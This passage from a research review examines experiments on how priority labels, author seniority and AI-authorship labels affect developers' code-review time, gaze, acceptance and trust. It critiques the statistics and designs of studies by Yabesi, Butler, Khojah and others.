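| Correct answers | 70% | 63% | 0.3 | 68% | 65% | 0.6 |

Participants spent 43 seconds (about 11%) longer on high-priority patches. If the 222 reviews were independent and evenly split between the labels, a rough 95% interval for the difference is 2 to 84 seconds. Participants also rated the overall quality of high-priority patches higher (p = 0.03), but the other five ratings did not differ significantly.

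Yabesi and colleagues conclude that priority changed how people reviewed the patches but not whether they decided to reuse the code. However, the data are also compatible with a sizeable effect on that decision. By the same rough calculation, the high-priority label could have changed acceptance by anywhere from -7 to +19 percentage points, and correct answers by anywhere from -5 to +19 points.

People also paid more attention to the unit tests, which check that individual parts of a program work, when a patch was labeled high priority, and more to the affected methods when it was labeled low priority. Extra attention to ordinary tests would do little to expose a planted SQL injection, since the vulnerable query passes them.

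The code author's experience made no significant difference to time, acceptance or correct answers, although participants looked more at the relevant methods when the author was senior. About 60% said that an author's experience didn't influence their decisions, which is consistent with the acceptance rates.

Professionals may react differently. Butler and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code, each attributed to either a Level 1 engineer (the most junior grade) or a Principal engineer. The engineers rated the same code 0.12 standard deviations less secure when it was attributed to the junior engineer (95% interval roughly 0.01 to 0.23). The number of comments they wrote didn't change, so there is no sign that they inspected code less carefully when it was attributed to the senior engineer.

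Butler and colleagues suggest that professionals are more used to judging people by rank than students are. Sample size could also explain the contrast, since Butler's team collected 1,788 reviews and an experiment with 222 could easily miss such a small effect. The students also generally gave senior authors higher ratings, but the difference was not significant.

The student experiment may be older than its date suggests, because Butler and colleagues cite what appears to be the same work as a 2024 conference paper. They also say it found that seniority affected review time, but *An Eye for Trust* reports nearly equal averages of 429 and 420 seconds. Its methods section also has an editing problem, because it opens by describing a different study, in which participants fixed bugs with help from a colleague or GitHub Copilot.

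### An urgent label is not a deadline

The experiment tested the effect of apparent importance, since "high priority" means that a bug matters, not that time is short. Participants had the same ten minutes whatever the label, and on average they finished with more than two minutes to spare. They also slowed down for high-priority patches, whereas people in a hurry would speed up. The results therefore can't show whether the developers who told Oh and colleagues that they felt rushed would have done better with more time.

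Experiments with real time limits suggest the opposite, though not always clearly. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a literature review, describes one in which people testing software by hand were less effective under time pressure, although they achieved more per minute. In another, people reviewing software requirements also detected defects less effectively under time pressure, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.34).

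A deadline's firmness may also matter. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) suggests that soft deadlines, where a feature can wait for the next release, reduce or remove the effects of time pressure. A priority label without a deadline is even softer. Researchers would have to vary the label and the time limit independently to separate the effects of importance and haste.

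### Human code labelled as AI-written

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people read code differently when they think an AI wrote it, by putting AI labels on code written by humans. The 32 participants worked at 20 software organisations and had seven years of experience on average. They reviewed four Python files, each presented as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague must approve. The files averaged 77 lines, and participants had up to ten minutes for each. The researchers adapted the code from versions of open-source projects that predate the release of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot.

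The label was a comment attributing the code below it to CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool. It included a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the editor highlighted the whole passage. The researchers chose seven passages to label, each 2 to 25 lines long.

The experiment used a crossover design, in which each participant reviewed two files with labels and two without. The researchers rotated the files and labels through eight orders, with four people in each, so 16 people saw each passage with a label and 16 saw it without one. The design also lets the analysis account for slow readers and for tiredness late in the session.

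Khojah and colleagues used a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a range of plausible effects and updates it with the data. This gives a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true effect if the model and its starting assumptions are sound.

For total fixation time, the estimated effect of the label was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.56. These numbers are on a logarithmic scale, so the estimate converts to a multiplier:

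*e*^0.33 ≈ 1.39

Participants spent about 39% longer looking at labelled code, with an interval from 9% to 75%. The model adjusts the effect for each passage, so the increase varied across the seven. Participants spent about 5 extra seconds on a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and about 15 extra seconds (60% more) on a 25-line passage.

The researchers conclude that the effect grows as code becomes more complex. But a constant percentage increase in reading time would also add more seconds to passages that take longer to read. The evidence that the percentage itself grows comes from only a few passages, and the intervals for individual passages are wide.

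Saccade length, the researchers' measure of thoroughness, hardly changed with the label. The estimate was 0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10, so eye jumps could have been anywhere from about 7% shorter to 11% longer. This makes a large shift from skimming to line-by-line reading unlikely. However, someone who reads every line twice makes jumps of the same length as someone who reads every line once, so people may still have checked the labelled code more thoroughly by rereading it.

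Participants may have spent extra time on AI-labelled code because it came with highlighting and a prompt, rather than because they were suspicious of AI. Unlabelled code had neither. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt in their review, some to check that the code matched it and others to understand the code. A human author's description of the task might have had the same effect. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same highlighting and description, and change only the author's name.

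### Other tests of an AI label

Butler and colleagues also varied whether the message accompanying the code said that the author had used AI. The statement had no detectable effect on ratings of the author's competence (−0.03 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.13 to 0.06). Nearly all of the engineers used AI to write code themselves, which may be why they didn't hold it against others. Some may also have overlooked the statement, which wasn't highlighted. When the researchers asked for the author's level, which was also on the screen, only 48% of answers matched it, although some participants apparently thought the question was about the author's skill.

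In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. AI models had written all the patches, but after each choice the researchers told participants that a human had written one of the two and let them reconsider. Most ignored this information, but some switched to the supposedly human patch. Both patches had passed the relevant tests, so switching reflects a preference about authorship rather than a failure to notice a flaw.

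An AI label may help more when people have to find and repair errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 28-person laboratory study by Tang and colleagues. Participants who knew that the code was AI-generated searched and verified more, and repaired the code better. The extra effort may have helped because people repairing code are already looking for something wrong, like the reviewers whom Braz and colleagues asked to focus on security.

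In a larger experiment, reported in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code changes labeled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Making code simpler to review may therefore help more than labeling who wrote it.

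### Stated trust, checking and misplaced trust

People can say they trust a tool, show trust by checking its work less, or trust it when it is wrong. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) treat trust as a matter of calibration, meaning that a reviewer's reliance on AI-written code should match the tool's ability, the risk of the change and the available evidence. Reviewers rely on the code too much if they approve it because it looks plausible, without adequate scrutiny, and too little if they reject useful code despite sufficient evidence. The researchers ran a survey, not an experiment, and asked 239 practitioners to rate their initial trust in the code. These ratings measure stated trust, and the paper doesn't present them as observations of what reviewers do.

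People's stated trust in AI may not match how carefully they check its work. One test manager in the study by Khojah and colleagues trusted AI-written code more than human code and said they paid it little attention unless they had time to spare, but eye tracking showed that they spent longer on the passages labelled as AI-written. Someone can also say they distrust an agent but approve a long run of its commands without reading them.

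A reviewer may reasonably skim code from a reliable tool, so less checking isn't necessarily a mistake. Trust is misplaced when the reviewer relies on the tool and the tool is wrong, so researchers can measure misplaced trust only if they know where the errors are and record who accepts them. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) describes such a study, in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions, lines that state what should be true at a given point in a program. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If they could answer only "correct" or "incorrect", they accepted about half of the incorrect assertions.

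The three main label experiments measured different parts of this:

| Experiment | Stated trust | Checking | Misplaced trust | Planted security flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yabesi and colleagues | Ratings of trustworthiness | Time and gaze | Only indirectly, through correct answers | None |
| Khojah and colleagues | Interviews | Time and gaze | Not measured | One "security risk", detection not scored |
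| Butler and colleagues | Ratings of the code and its author | Number of comments | Not measured | Planted bugs, detection not scored |

None of these experiments provides a miss rate for security flaws. Khojah and colleagues planted the security risk along with ordinary faults to make the reviews realistic, and told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed. But the researchers could still match participants' written comments on each file to the gaze recordings to find out who never looked at the risky code, who looked but didn't report it, and who reported it. This would show whether reviewers overlook such a flaw or see it without recognising it, although with only 16 people in each condition, the researchers could detect only a large effect of the label.
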